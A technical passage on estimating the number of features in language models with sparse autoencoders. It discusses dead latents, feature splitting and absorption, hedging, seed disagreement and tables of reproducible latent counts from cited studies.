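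Wang and colleagues also discuss how the optimiser can cause dead latents. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps a running average of past gradients for every latent. If a latent has been inactive for a while, this average is out of date, and the latent's next update can be disproportionately large and silence it permanently. In an SAE with a million latents, a version of Adam that updates only active latents, together with better starting directions, reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

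### Scoring that favours long vectors

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, identify another cause of dead latents in the encoder. An ordinary encoder scores each latent with a dot product, which is the cosine between the activation vector and the latent's row of encoder weights, multiplied by the lengths of both. Latents with long rows are selected more often than their direction warrants, and long activation vectors raise all the scores. Latents that are not selected get no training and may die. They replaced the dot product with the cosine multiplied by a learned power of the activation vector's length.

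One comparison used SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the language model Qwen3-8B. With dot-product scoring, 77.4% of the latents were dead, leaving about 3,700 live, while cosine scoring reduced the dead share to 28.2%, leaving about 11,800 live. Tripling the width of the ordinary dot-product SAE raised its dead share to 89.4%, leaving about 5,200 live.

The difference disappeared in their main experiment, which used an auxiliary loss and 65,536 latents. Nearly all latents were alive with either type of scoring, but only 8,661 of the ordinary SAE's 64,450 live latents had a counterpart with a similar direction and similar activations in the cosine SAE. For the rest, 86% of activations fell on the quarter of inputs with the longest vectors. Naihin and Stambler conclude that these latents mainly detect length, though they concede that the latents may encode something else that their tests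 missed. If they are right, the live count includes tens of thousands of latents that respond mainly to a vector's length instead of what it represents.

The auxiliary loss didn't always keep latents alive. When Naihin and Stambler switched from BatchTopK to ordinary TopK in a shorter run with the dot product, the share of dead latents rose from 0% to 91.7% with the auxiliary loss still on. The change in how the SAE selected its active latents thus cut the live count from 65,536 to about 5,400. This is a problem for the estimator because TopK has the best record of recovering planted features.

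### Combining the count with agreement

A live count is worth interpreting only if it stays about the same under changes in training that shouldn't affect N. At a minimum, a researcher should subtract the average activation, check the effective rank, and train some SAEs both with and without the auxiliary loss. If the counts with and without the loss differ as much as 6,932 and 32,670, neither is an estimate of N. Tests on planted data should use the same average and spread across directions as the real activations. Otherwise, the tests leave out two known causes of dead latents.

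The table uses the reverse score from the previous section (wide into narrow, live latents only) because an agreement score that includes dead latents would not be separate evidence from the dead-latent count. The table's interpretations follow from the arguments above and have not been tested systematically.

| Live count | Reverse agreement score | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
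| Levels off | Stops rising near 1, at about the same width | The series has passed the number of features these SAEs can learn | Repeat with a different L0, window and initialisation |
| Levels off | Keeps rising, or stays low | Latents are dying for other reasons, or different SAEs keep different latents | Subtract the average and improve the starting directions |
| Far below the width in every SAE, but growing | Any | Training is failing, as for Llama's attention outputs | Fix the training before estimating anything |
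| Equals the width throughout | Low and flat, or rising | Every SAE may still be narrower than N | Train wider SAEs |
| Equals the width throughout | Levels off near 1 | Surplus latents survive as duplicates | Count duplicates and switch off the auxiliary loss |
| Equals the width throughout | Falls, or levels off well below 1 | Surplus latents fit noise, combinations or narrower versions of features | Check for feature splitting |

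## Checking for feature splitting and absorption

When the number of live latents keeps growing and the reverse agreement score falls, the extra latents may be narrower versions or combinations of features that smaller dictionaries already had. Related features can also cause a less visible error, in which the count reaches a clean plateau at the wrong number, or at the right number but with the wrong directions.

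### One latent becomes several

Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) described it in SAEs trained on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

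At least one of these distinctions affects the model's predictions. The tokeniser, which splits text into pieces before the model processes it, keeps adjacent digits together. A piece made of digits is therefore never followed by another one, and the latent for digits makes the model less likely to predict a digit next. That is a good reason to count such a latent as a feature.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would return an idealised set of features, which smaller SAEs cover more coarsely. If so, the number of live latents should level off, though perhaps only at a very large width. They thought this made the correct number less important than it might seem, because a small dictionary can still summarise the full set. They also noticed that latents merge as well as split from one width to the next, so they don't form a simple tree.

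### A general latent with holes

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word in the language model Gemma-2-2b. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, a latent activated on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead.

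The direction of this second latent contained a little of the "starts with S" direction, which the researchers had found separately with a classifier trained on the correct letters. Their cosine similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before setting it to zero.

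Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their figures are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominated.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours merged latents

Suppose an experimenter plants three features, p, c₁ and c₂, at right angles to each other. Each has length 1 and, when active, strength 1. The parent p could stand for "dog" and the children c₁ and c₂ for two breeds, so a child can be active only when p is.

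If decoder directions have length 1, the triangle inequality implies that latent activations that reconstruct an input x exactly must sum to at least ‖x‖. The sum equals ‖x‖ only if every active latent points along x. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest when each distinct input has its own latent, regardless of which features make up the input.

First let p always occur with exactly one child, so that the only inputs are p + c₁ and p + c₂. Separate latents for the three features have a penalty of 2 on every input. Two latents along p + c₁ and p + c₂ have a penalty of √2, or 1.41. A third latent has nothing left to do, so it dies. Wider dictionaries learn the same two directions, and both agreement and the live count give two features instead of three. (It is hard to blame the SAE, since data with only two distinct inputs contain no evidence for a third feature.)

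If p also occurs alone, the dictionary with the lowest loss consists of p, p + c₁ and p + c₂. It gives the correct count of three features, and dictionaries of this kind match each other perfectly, but two of the three directions are wrong. A one-layer encoder can easily implement this solution. The latent for p takes the dot product of the input with p − c₁ − c₂, which is 1 when p occurs alone and 0 when a child is present. The other two latents take the dot product with √2c₁ and √2c₂.

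Chanin and colleagues got this result when they trained an SAE on similar data. The data had four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, and the SAE had four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the SAE learned the parent, the sum of parent and child, and the two unrelated features. The parent's latent did not fire whenever the child was active.

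An SAE can also merge features that don't form a hierarchy. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of inputs that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE might learn the six features, but a larger one can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and activate only one per input. The penalty is again √2 instead of 2.

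| Planted data | Planted features | Live latents in the cheapest dictionary | Agreement between such dictionaries | Average similarity to the planted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent always with one child | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Parent sometimes alone | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Three colours, three shapes | 6 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The two signals can therefore agree on a number that is too low, correct or too high. Merging can also benefit TopK SAEs, even though they have no L1 penalty, because a merged latent takes up one of the k places instead of two.

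Agreement does fall when only the larger of two dictionaries has merged its latents. If the smaller one contains p and the larger one contains only p + c₁ and p + c₂, the best match for p has a cosine of 0.71. The match can be much worse in a real SAE. By the formula for mixed directions, the value of 0.12 for "short" corresponds to a child about eight times as strong as the parent. If a larger SAE had only latents like that one, a "starts with S" latent from a smaller SAE would have no good match in it.

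But if the general latent remains, agreement barely changes. Removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent would leave a direction whose cosine with the original is 0.99. Someone who looks only at directions will not see that the "starts with S" latent no longer activates on "short".

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues asked whether the extra latents in a wider SAE contain new information or repackage what a smaller SAE already had. Lee Sharkey, who had helped propose the estimate in 2022, was a coauthor. The team used eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

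SAE stitching takes a latent from the larger SAE and adds its contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the smaller SAE lacked information that the latent provides, and the latent is called novel. If the error rises, the stitched SAE now represents the same information twice, and the latent is called a reconstruction latent.

There are too many combinations of latents to test, so Leask and colleagues classified each latent in the larger dictionary by its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. For GPT-2, they called a latent novel if this similarity was below 0.7, because adding such latents to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its reconstruction error.

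The parent–child example gives almost the same threshold. Suppose the small SAE contains p but neither child, and c₁ has strength r. On the input p + rc₁, the small SAE misses c₁, so its squared error is r². Adding the merged latent supplies c₁ but also a second copy of p, so the squared error becomes 1. The merged latent therefore helps only if r is above 1, which means the latent's cosine with p is below 0.71. This threshold is not universal, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

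Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had a cosine similarity below the threshold with every latent in the 768-wide SAE. One of these, for the phrase "make sure", had closest matches with cosines of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.48 on inputs where this latent was inactive and by 0.77 where it was active, so the smaller SAE evidently failed to capture something about the phrase.

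The researchers then turned each SAE into the next larger one, from 768 latents to 12,288 in four steps. At each step they added the novel latents, then swapped groups of similar latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE. Both operations lowered the error on average. Adding novel latents raised L0, but swapping lowered it on average, so the larger SAE represented some of the same information with fewer active latents. Some of the new latents were close to several old ones, as "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square".

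To test whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs that take another SAE's decoder directions as their data. A meta-SAE with 2,304 latents described each direction in the 49,152-wide SAE using about four of its own latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. In a test with 1,000 latents, a language model used descriptions of each latent's parts to pick that latent out of five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of width 3,072.

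The paper concludes that no single width gives canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. If that is right, there is no N to estimate from an agreement curve. The evidence is strong that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, but testing whether new information runs out at some width would require SAEs wider than 12,288.

The evidence from meta-SAEs is harder to interpret. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A latent for "blue square" consists entirely of its parts, while a latent along p + c₁ combines a parent with a component of its own. The unexplained 45% could be made up of such components, such as what remains of Einstein after removing science and Germany. In that case, it is right to count the latent as one feature even though its direction is wrong. Alternatively, the meta-SAE's 2,304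 latents may have been too few.

Sparsity is another possible explanation. The best L0 should rise with width until the SAE has enough latents, but all eight GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 between 35 and 44. The wider ones may therefore have been too sparse, which encourages merging.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Training narrower SAEs reduces absorption, but an SAE with too few latents mixes features that have no latent of their own into the latents it has (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*). Mixing them in lowers the reconstruction error, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't always help.

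Their simplest experiment had two planted features and one latent. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs, and the second was active on a fifth of those inputs and no others. A latent along the first feature would leave an average squared error of 0.05, because it doesn't reconstruct the second. Adding the second feature to the latent's direction, at 24% of the first's weight, lowers the error to 0.038, the minimum for a single latent without offsets. The trained SAE learned a latent that gave the second feature about a quarter of the first's weight.

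When the second feature could occur alone but tended to occur with the first, a strong L1 penalty prevented the mixing. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second, and the L1 penalty did not change this. In both cases, an SAE with two latents learned the two features correctly.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained pieces of features that now had their own latents, they should lose those pieces. Chanin and colleagues measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the same quantity for random directions. The baseline was a copy of the SAE trained on the same extra data without the added latents. On Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below,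 but still above zero at 65,536, the largest tested.

This is consistent with the network having more than 65,536 features, but doesn't establish that it does. If new latents keep splitting old ones, they might also keep moving the old ones even after every feature has a latent.

Hedging changes the left side of the agreement curve by making a narrow dictionary agree less with a correct wide dictionary and more with one that has merged its latents. In the example where p always occurs with one child, and both children are equally common, the best direction for an SAE with a single latent is 2p + c₁ + c₂. This direction has a cosine of 0.82 with p and 0.87 with either merged latent. A pure latent for p would have cosines of 1 and 0.71.

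### Features that are not single directions

The planted features so far have been separate directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that occupy several dimensions, so that an active feature contributes a point on a curve or surface, called a manifold, instead of an amount along a line. In one experiment, L1 SAEs trained to reconstruct points on a circle could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter stretch.

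The penalty explains why. Place m latents at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and rebuild every point exactly from its two nearest latents. The average L1 penalty is

tan(π/m) / (π/m)

This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight, 1.01 for 16 and 1.003 for 32. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so adding another latent always helps, though the gain soon becomes tiny. In practice, other features would compete for these latents, and a trained encoder would not find the best activations exactly.

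The estimate works poorly on a circle. Every latent in an evenly spaced dictionary of eight has a match within 11.25° in any evenly spaced dictionary of 16, which is a cosine of at least 0.98. The dictionaries therefore agree almost perfectly even though no direction is special, and the number of live latents can grow with the width. The previous section's table listed this combination of high agreement and a growing live count as a sign of duplicates.

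*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) distinguishes this kind of tiling from a global solution, in which a small group of latents spans the whole manifold. For a circle, three directions 120° apart are enough, and every point can be built from at most two of them. The same feature could therefore add three latents to the count or several dozen, depending on which solution the SAE learns.

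### The argument that parents come back

Peng and colleagues accept that splitting happens but argue that it is temporary. Their recovery principle, that SAEs learn the most frequent features first, originally relied on the assumption that no feature always accompanies another. Theorem 3 extends it to families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. According to the theorem, an SAE of width m with the right sparsity and a nearly optimal error recovers all three members of a family if the family's frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all families beyond the m/3 most common.

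This doesn't contradict the parent–child example, which gave two latents, because the theorem requires the strengths of parent and child to vary separately. If both vary uniformly between 0 and 1, a latent along p + c₁ misses an eighth of the inputs' total squared length, since it can represent only equal amounts of the two. A third latent can reduce this error, but a narrow SAE may first use its latents elsewhere, where they reduce the error more, and add a third one for the family only when it is wide enough.

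Recovery here means that some latent is active on nearly the same inputs as the feature. The theorem does not guarantee the right direction, for a reason that matters to any method based on cosines. If the parent has strength a and the child strength b, then for any λ of 0 or more

ap + bc₁ = (a + λb)p + b(c₁ − λp)

Both sides use two latents that are active on the same inputs, and the training objective of a TopK SAE favors neither. With λ = 1, the child's latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with c₁. Two SAEs can therefore recover the same family but learn different directions for it.

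An L1 penalty would favour λ = 0. But if the child is always weaker than the parent, negative values of λ also work and give a lower penalty, and they add some of the parent to the child's latent. This is partial absorption, in which the parent's latent activates more weakly but does not drop to zero.

Peng and colleagues then tested SAEs on two text-embedding models using three known hierarchies: places, biological species and the first letters of words. For each category, they picked the latent that identified it best on one set of examples and scored that latent on another set. The average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies, so the wide SAEs had not replaced latents for general categories with latents for specific ones.

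The prefix "a" shows a parent disappearing and returning. These are the shares of inputs on which the latent for "a" was active in SAEs on one of the models:

| Width | Words starting with "ab" | Words starting with "ap" | Words starting with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of these inputs in place of the "a" latent, and their directions contained some of the general "a" direction. The "a" latent still pointed mostly the same way as at the other widths, so its best cosine would have been little indication that it now missed most of its inputs.

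Width probably did not bring the parent back. Peng and colleagues used k = 32 up to width 4,096, k = 64 up to 32,768, and k = 128 only for the two widest SAEs, which also scored best. When they raised k in the smaller SAEs to match, the dip for "a" disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. That is encouraging for the estimate, because k is easier to change than the structure of the network's features. But the three hierarchies are weaker evidence for a return at large widths than they first appear. The tests covered only embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

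### What each account predicts for the curve

If Peng and colleagues are right, agreement should dip at middle widths when k is too small there. For example, if the strengths in a family vary, an SAE that gives the family one latent has an agreement of about 0.85 with wider SAEs. With two latents, p + c₁ and p + c₂, agreement with a dictionary that contains the separate features falls to 0.71. With three latents, it can rise to 1, or somewhat less if the SAEs settle on different values of λ. A researcher who stopped the series at the middle widths would see agreement falling and might conclude that she had passed N, even though the SAEs were still too narrow.

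The other accounts predict different curves. The agreement score in the table excludes dead latents, and the table's entries are deductions from the examples above, not experimental results.

| Account | Agreement of narrow with wide dictionaries | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting is temporary | May dip at middle widths, then rises | Level off at N |
| Absorption is permanent | High once the merged latents are in place | Level off at N, or below it if some parents never occur alone |
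| Wide SAEs learn combinations | Falls while combinations replace features | Grow past N |
| Narrow SAEs hedge | Slightly too low until the SAE has enough latents | Equal the width up to N |
| Features are continuous | Stays high | Keep growing slowly |

A real network could have some absorbed families, some separated ones and a few circles in between. The average would then be hard to interpret, so it is better to look at individual latents.

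### Checks on a series of dictionaries

In earlier comparisons on a small transformer, the distribution of best cosines had one peak near 1 and another near the chance level. Merged latents should fall between the two. An equal mix of two orthogonal directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, but the merged latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" contained the general "a" direction at less than half the strength of their own, which gives a cosine of about 0.4 with the general direction. They would still stand out, because chance is below 0.1 in that model's 3,072 dimensions.

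A low cosine doesn't always mean that a feature is missing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs of the same width trained with different random seeds. Latents with no counterpart in other runs still spanned much the same subspace from run to run. The same thing happened in synthetic data with planted features that shared a few dimensions. Before treating unmatched latents as new features or noise, a researcher should check whether the other dictionary covers the same space with different directions.

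**Stitching** can distinguish "blue square" from p + c₁, which the cosine alone can't do because both can have a best match of 0.71. If the smaller dictionary already has "blue" and "square", adding the "blue square" latent counts both twice and raises the squared error from 0 to 2. If the dictionary has p but not c₁, adding p + c₁ leaves the error unchanged when parent and child are equally strong and lowers it when the child is stronger. Adding another latent on a circle that the smaller SAE already covers also raises the error. The number of novel latents is therefore better to plot against width than the number of live ones. It should fall towards zero once the width passes N, even if combinations and tiles keep the live count growing. For this test, latents should be added one at a time, without relying on a cosine threshold from another model.

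**Known hierarchies.** First letters, places and species have known members, so a researcher can measure how often the general latent is active on each subcategory. An average over the whole category could hide a failure on a single word, such as "short". The researcher needs to test at least two values of k at each width to separate the effects of width and sparsity. Comparing the directions of sibling latents is a quick additional check. Merged latents all include their parent's direction, so their own directions are similar, with a cosine of 0.5 in the example with equal strengths. For latents that detect prefixes starting with "a", Peng and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.144 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at 131,072, though k again doubled between the two widths.

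**Matryoshka SAEs** discourage absorption, because the error of the nested inner parts increases when a general latent fails to fire where it should. But the inner parts are themselves narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues balanced the two problems by adjusting the weight of each part in the loss. They first tested this on synthetic data with one parent feature and three child features, using an SAE whose inner part had one latent. When the inner part had a weight of 0.25, hedging and absorption roughly cancelled, and the SAE learned nearly perfect directions. On Gemma-2-2b, giving each part about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better on several benchmarks than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE.

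They did not use these SAEs to count features, but the comparison is simple to set up. A researcher can train an ordinary series, a standard Matryoshka series and a balanced one on the same activations, with the same widths and k. If novel latents run out at about the same width in all three, absorption and hedging probably have little effect on the estimate. If they run out at very different widths, the estimate depends on the training loss, and the researcher would need planted data with a similar hierarchy to find out which series gives the estimate closest to N.

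## Applying the estimate to language models

Conjecture's researchers tried their method on a language model in the post that proposed it. They trained a small transformer on the Wikipedia part of the Pile, a large public text dataset. The model had 31 million parameters, six layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They then trained SAEs on its MLP activations, which come from the parts of a transformer that process each text position separately, and made the same plots as for the planted data.

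### The figure of 100,000

The plots for the language model looked quite different from those for planted data. No latents died, even in the largest dictionaries. Agreement between widths was low at every setting, so dictionaries of different sizes had often learned different directions. The heatmap did show a faint band of higher agreement, as the one for planted data had, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it ended within the widths they had tried.

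According to the surplus-latent argument, a dictionary without dead latents has no more latents than there are features. Conjecture therefore reported "very weak, tentative evidence" for more than 100,000 features, which it called a lower bound. That is about 390 features per residual dimension, compared with two per dimension in the planted data. The researchers pointed out that 256 dimensions can hold that many directions, and that the model's vocabulary was similar in size to this estimate.

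As the researchers acknowledged, spare latents can also stay alive by fitting noise. The L1 penalty may have contributed too. Because Conjecture divided it by the width, a dictionary of 100,000 latents got a penalty about 200 times weaker than one of 512 at the same coefficient. (Conjecture tried a range of coefficients, so this would not have affected all of its SAEs equally.)

The low agreement is another reason to doubt the figure. If all the SAEs were too narrow and had learned the most common features, they should have agreed well. Their disagreement suggests that they did not learn the features reliably, and a live count from such SAEs is weak evidence about N.

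Sharkey later wrote that he regretted giving a specific number, because many people seemed to have read too much into it despite the caveats. He thought he could have avoided this by leaving out the figure or all the language-model results. He did not replace the number with another estimate. In the same comment, he said that SAE features are probably too granular and don't necessarily match the divisions the network uses. If so, even a perfect count of live latents would overestimate the number of features in the network.

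### A smaller model in 2023

In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides on work from early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge moved to a much smaller model. It still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions and its MLP activations had 64. They also made the planted data harder by using eight features per dimension instead of two and making feature frequencies follow a power law.

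The plots for the language model and the planted data now looked much more alike. Very tentatively, the researchers estimated that the third layer's MLP had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per dimension. They suspected that severely undertrained SAEs had caused the mismatch in 2022. That is plausible, but they had also changed the model and the planted data, so the comparison doesn't show which change reduced the mismatch.

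They also tried to label the latents by looking at the text that activated each one most strongly, and estimated that about 600 were easy to label. The slides list a random sample of 31. One latent responds to commas after numbers, another to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to the first 9 in dates such as 1985. The researchers marked six of the 31 as polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, and one as possibly dead. Another five have labels that combine different things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im".

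That leaves 19 clear cases, or 61%, which would be about 630 latents in a dictionary of 1,024. With a sample this small, the result is compatible with anything from about 450 to 800 latents.

Later work suggests that labels are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatically generated labels for these latents could still score highly, although few of the latents reappeared after retraining with other seeds. Human judgment may be more reliable than an automatic procedure, but a clear label does not show that the network uses the feature.

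The June 2023 replication used another small transformer and, unlike Conjecture, found many unused latents. In the follow-up on the two groups of latents, fewer than a quarter of the latents at width 4,096 had a close match in a larger dictionary, so at most about 1,000 directions were reproducible. Although the model was different from Conjecture's, this result does not support a count in the hundreds of thousands for models of this size.

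### How much training is enough

Later experiments on language models support Sharkey's suspicion about undertraining.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. A small fraction of the data was often enough to bring reconstruction close to that of the 500-million SAE. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, only 2% of latents at 5 million activations had a strict one-to-one match in the 500-million SAE, and 29% did at 50 million. A researcher who stopped training when the loss flattened could therefore get very low agreement between widths just because the SAEs had seen too little data.

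More data helps only if there is a unique set of features to find. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random part of the data will eventually learn the same directions as one trained on all of it. Their proof assumes that training finds a best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. The second assumption is close to the disputed one, that the network has a definite set of features.

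Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, followed SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, a small language model, from 50 million to 1 billion training tokens. They trained three SAEs per setting from different seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had no such match in either. Among the latents that were either stable or unstable, excluding those that rarely fired, the stable share rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion.

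Training even longer does not remove all the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 for up to 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that almost never reappeared in other SAEs fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share that almost always reappeared kept rising slowly. A billion tokens may therefore be too few for a stable count, though it is far more than some SAEs are trained on.

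### Disagreement between seeds

Two SAEs of different widths may learn different features for reasons unrelated to width, since SAEs of the same width also learn different features when they start from different random weights.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, measures this on several language models. They match the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and call a feature shared if both matchings pair the same two latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%.

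The overlap fell as the SAEs got wider. We would expect this if wider dictionaries contain more rare features, because latents that rarely fire were the least likely to have a counterpart in every other run. (The relationship wasn't entirely regular, and many unmatched latents fired often.) Agreement can therefore decline with width for reasons other than the width passing N.

The choice of k can affect the estimate more than the width does. In the Pythia-70m SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens, 64.2% of latents were stable at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. These percentages correspond to about 5,300, 4,600 and 280 stable latents, at the same width and on the same layer. Dead latents explain only part of the drop. About 69% of latents were dead at k = 256, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable. The model has 512 dimensions, so k = 256 allows half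 as many active latents as there are dimensions, which leaves little sparsity to exploit.

Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at higher k, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. But SAEs that are too sparse can make the same mistakes in every run, so greater agreement doesn't show that the lowest k is the right one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest an L0 of about 200 for Gemma-2-2b, well above the k = 64 that is common in these comparisons.

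The share of latents that reappear across runs also depends on the type of SAE. In one comparison on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52% of the latents in a TopK SAE with k = 64 reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. In an L1 SAE with almost the same number of active latents, 81% did, but that SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

| Network | Latents | SAE | Share of latents that recur | Number |
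|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | TopK | 30%, in one other run | 39,000 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | TopK | 42%, in one other run | 13,800 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | TopK, k = 64 | 52%, in at least 95% of runs | 8,600 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | L1, L0 = 62 | 81%, in at least 95% of runs | 13,300 |
| Pythia-70m | 8,192 | TopK, k = 64 | 64%, in both other runs | 5,300 |
| Pythia-70m | 8,192 | TopK, k = 256 | 3.4%, in both other runs | 280 |

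The rows use different matching rules, so they should not be ranked. They also probably overstate how reproducible the latents are. All three teams trained every SAE on the data in the same order, and Lim and colleagues point out that this makes the runs easier to match.

Public SAEs can have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection. They suspect that this explains the good matches another team found between neighbouring layers. Anyone comparing widths within such a collection should first check that the agreement holds when the seed changes.

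Latents that recur are not necessarily features, either. Lim and colleagues found that the best predictor of a latent's stability was how close its direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find the isolated latents. The matched pairs fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the latents were not just matching any nearby direction.

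One explanation is that crowded regions contain important concepts, which every run represents with many latents. However, merged latents would also be crowded, since they all contain their parent's direction. If p + c₁ and p + c₂ appear in every run, both count as stable even though neither is a feature. Nobody has tested how much merging contributes to the result.

### Reproducible latents at growing widths

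If a network has a finite number of features, the number of reproducible latents should stop growing once the SAEs are wide enough to contain all the features they can learn. This number is better to plot than the share of latents that are reproducible, because the share falls as soon as a dictionary has surplus latents and can also fall earlier.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs in their main experiment on GPT-2, and smaller sets at three widths on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2b. They report the shares of latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Multiplying these by the widths gives the following numbers:

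| Network and layer | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 7,300 | 14,400 | 28,300 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 6,900 | 18,300 | 41,500 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 8,400 | 18,600 | 20,700 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 7,600 | 17,300 | 29,900 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 7 | 10,700 | 21,200 | 38,500 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 18 | 11,200 | 20,600 | 33,400 |

For layer 7 of GPT-2, the number of reproducible latents almost doubles each time the SAE's width doubles, and their share of all latents hardly changes (44.7%, 44.0% and 43.2%). The number shows no sign of approaching a limit. For layer 18 of Gemma, the share falls faster, but the second doubling of width still adds more reproducible latents than the first.

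Only layer 7 of Pythia-160M looks as if it might be levelling off, at around 20,000. I would not take this as an estimate of N.

The layers before and after this layer show no such limit. At the largest width, 46.8% of this layer's latents almost never reappeared, compared with 4.9% at layer 4 and 11.4% at layer 10. The limit is more likely due to a problem in training than to a middle layer having far fewer features than its neighbours.

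Small differences between such numbers mean little, because the paper gives two different shares for nominally the same SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, 44.7% in the comparison of widths and 52.2% in the comparison of SAE types.

Peng and colleagues covered a much larger range of widths with their SAEs on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. These are the numbers of persistent latents, those with a match in every larger SAE, at three widths:

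| Width | Gemini | Nemotron | Larger SAEs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 | 259 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 2,974 | 2,841 | 5 |
| 32,768 | 15,881 | 12,750 | 2 |

Each step multiplies the width by eight. For Gemini, the number of persistent latents grows almost tenfold in the first step and 5.3-fold in the second. The number is still growing quickly at a width of 32,768, but now more slowly than the width.

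These numbers are hard to compare because the narrower SAEs were tested against more of the others, as the last column shows. Each additional comparison can only remove latents from the persistent set, so the test is strictest for the narrowest SAEs, and the true growth is probably slower than the table suggests. A fairer test would compare each SAE with the same number of larger ones, such as those two and four times as wide.

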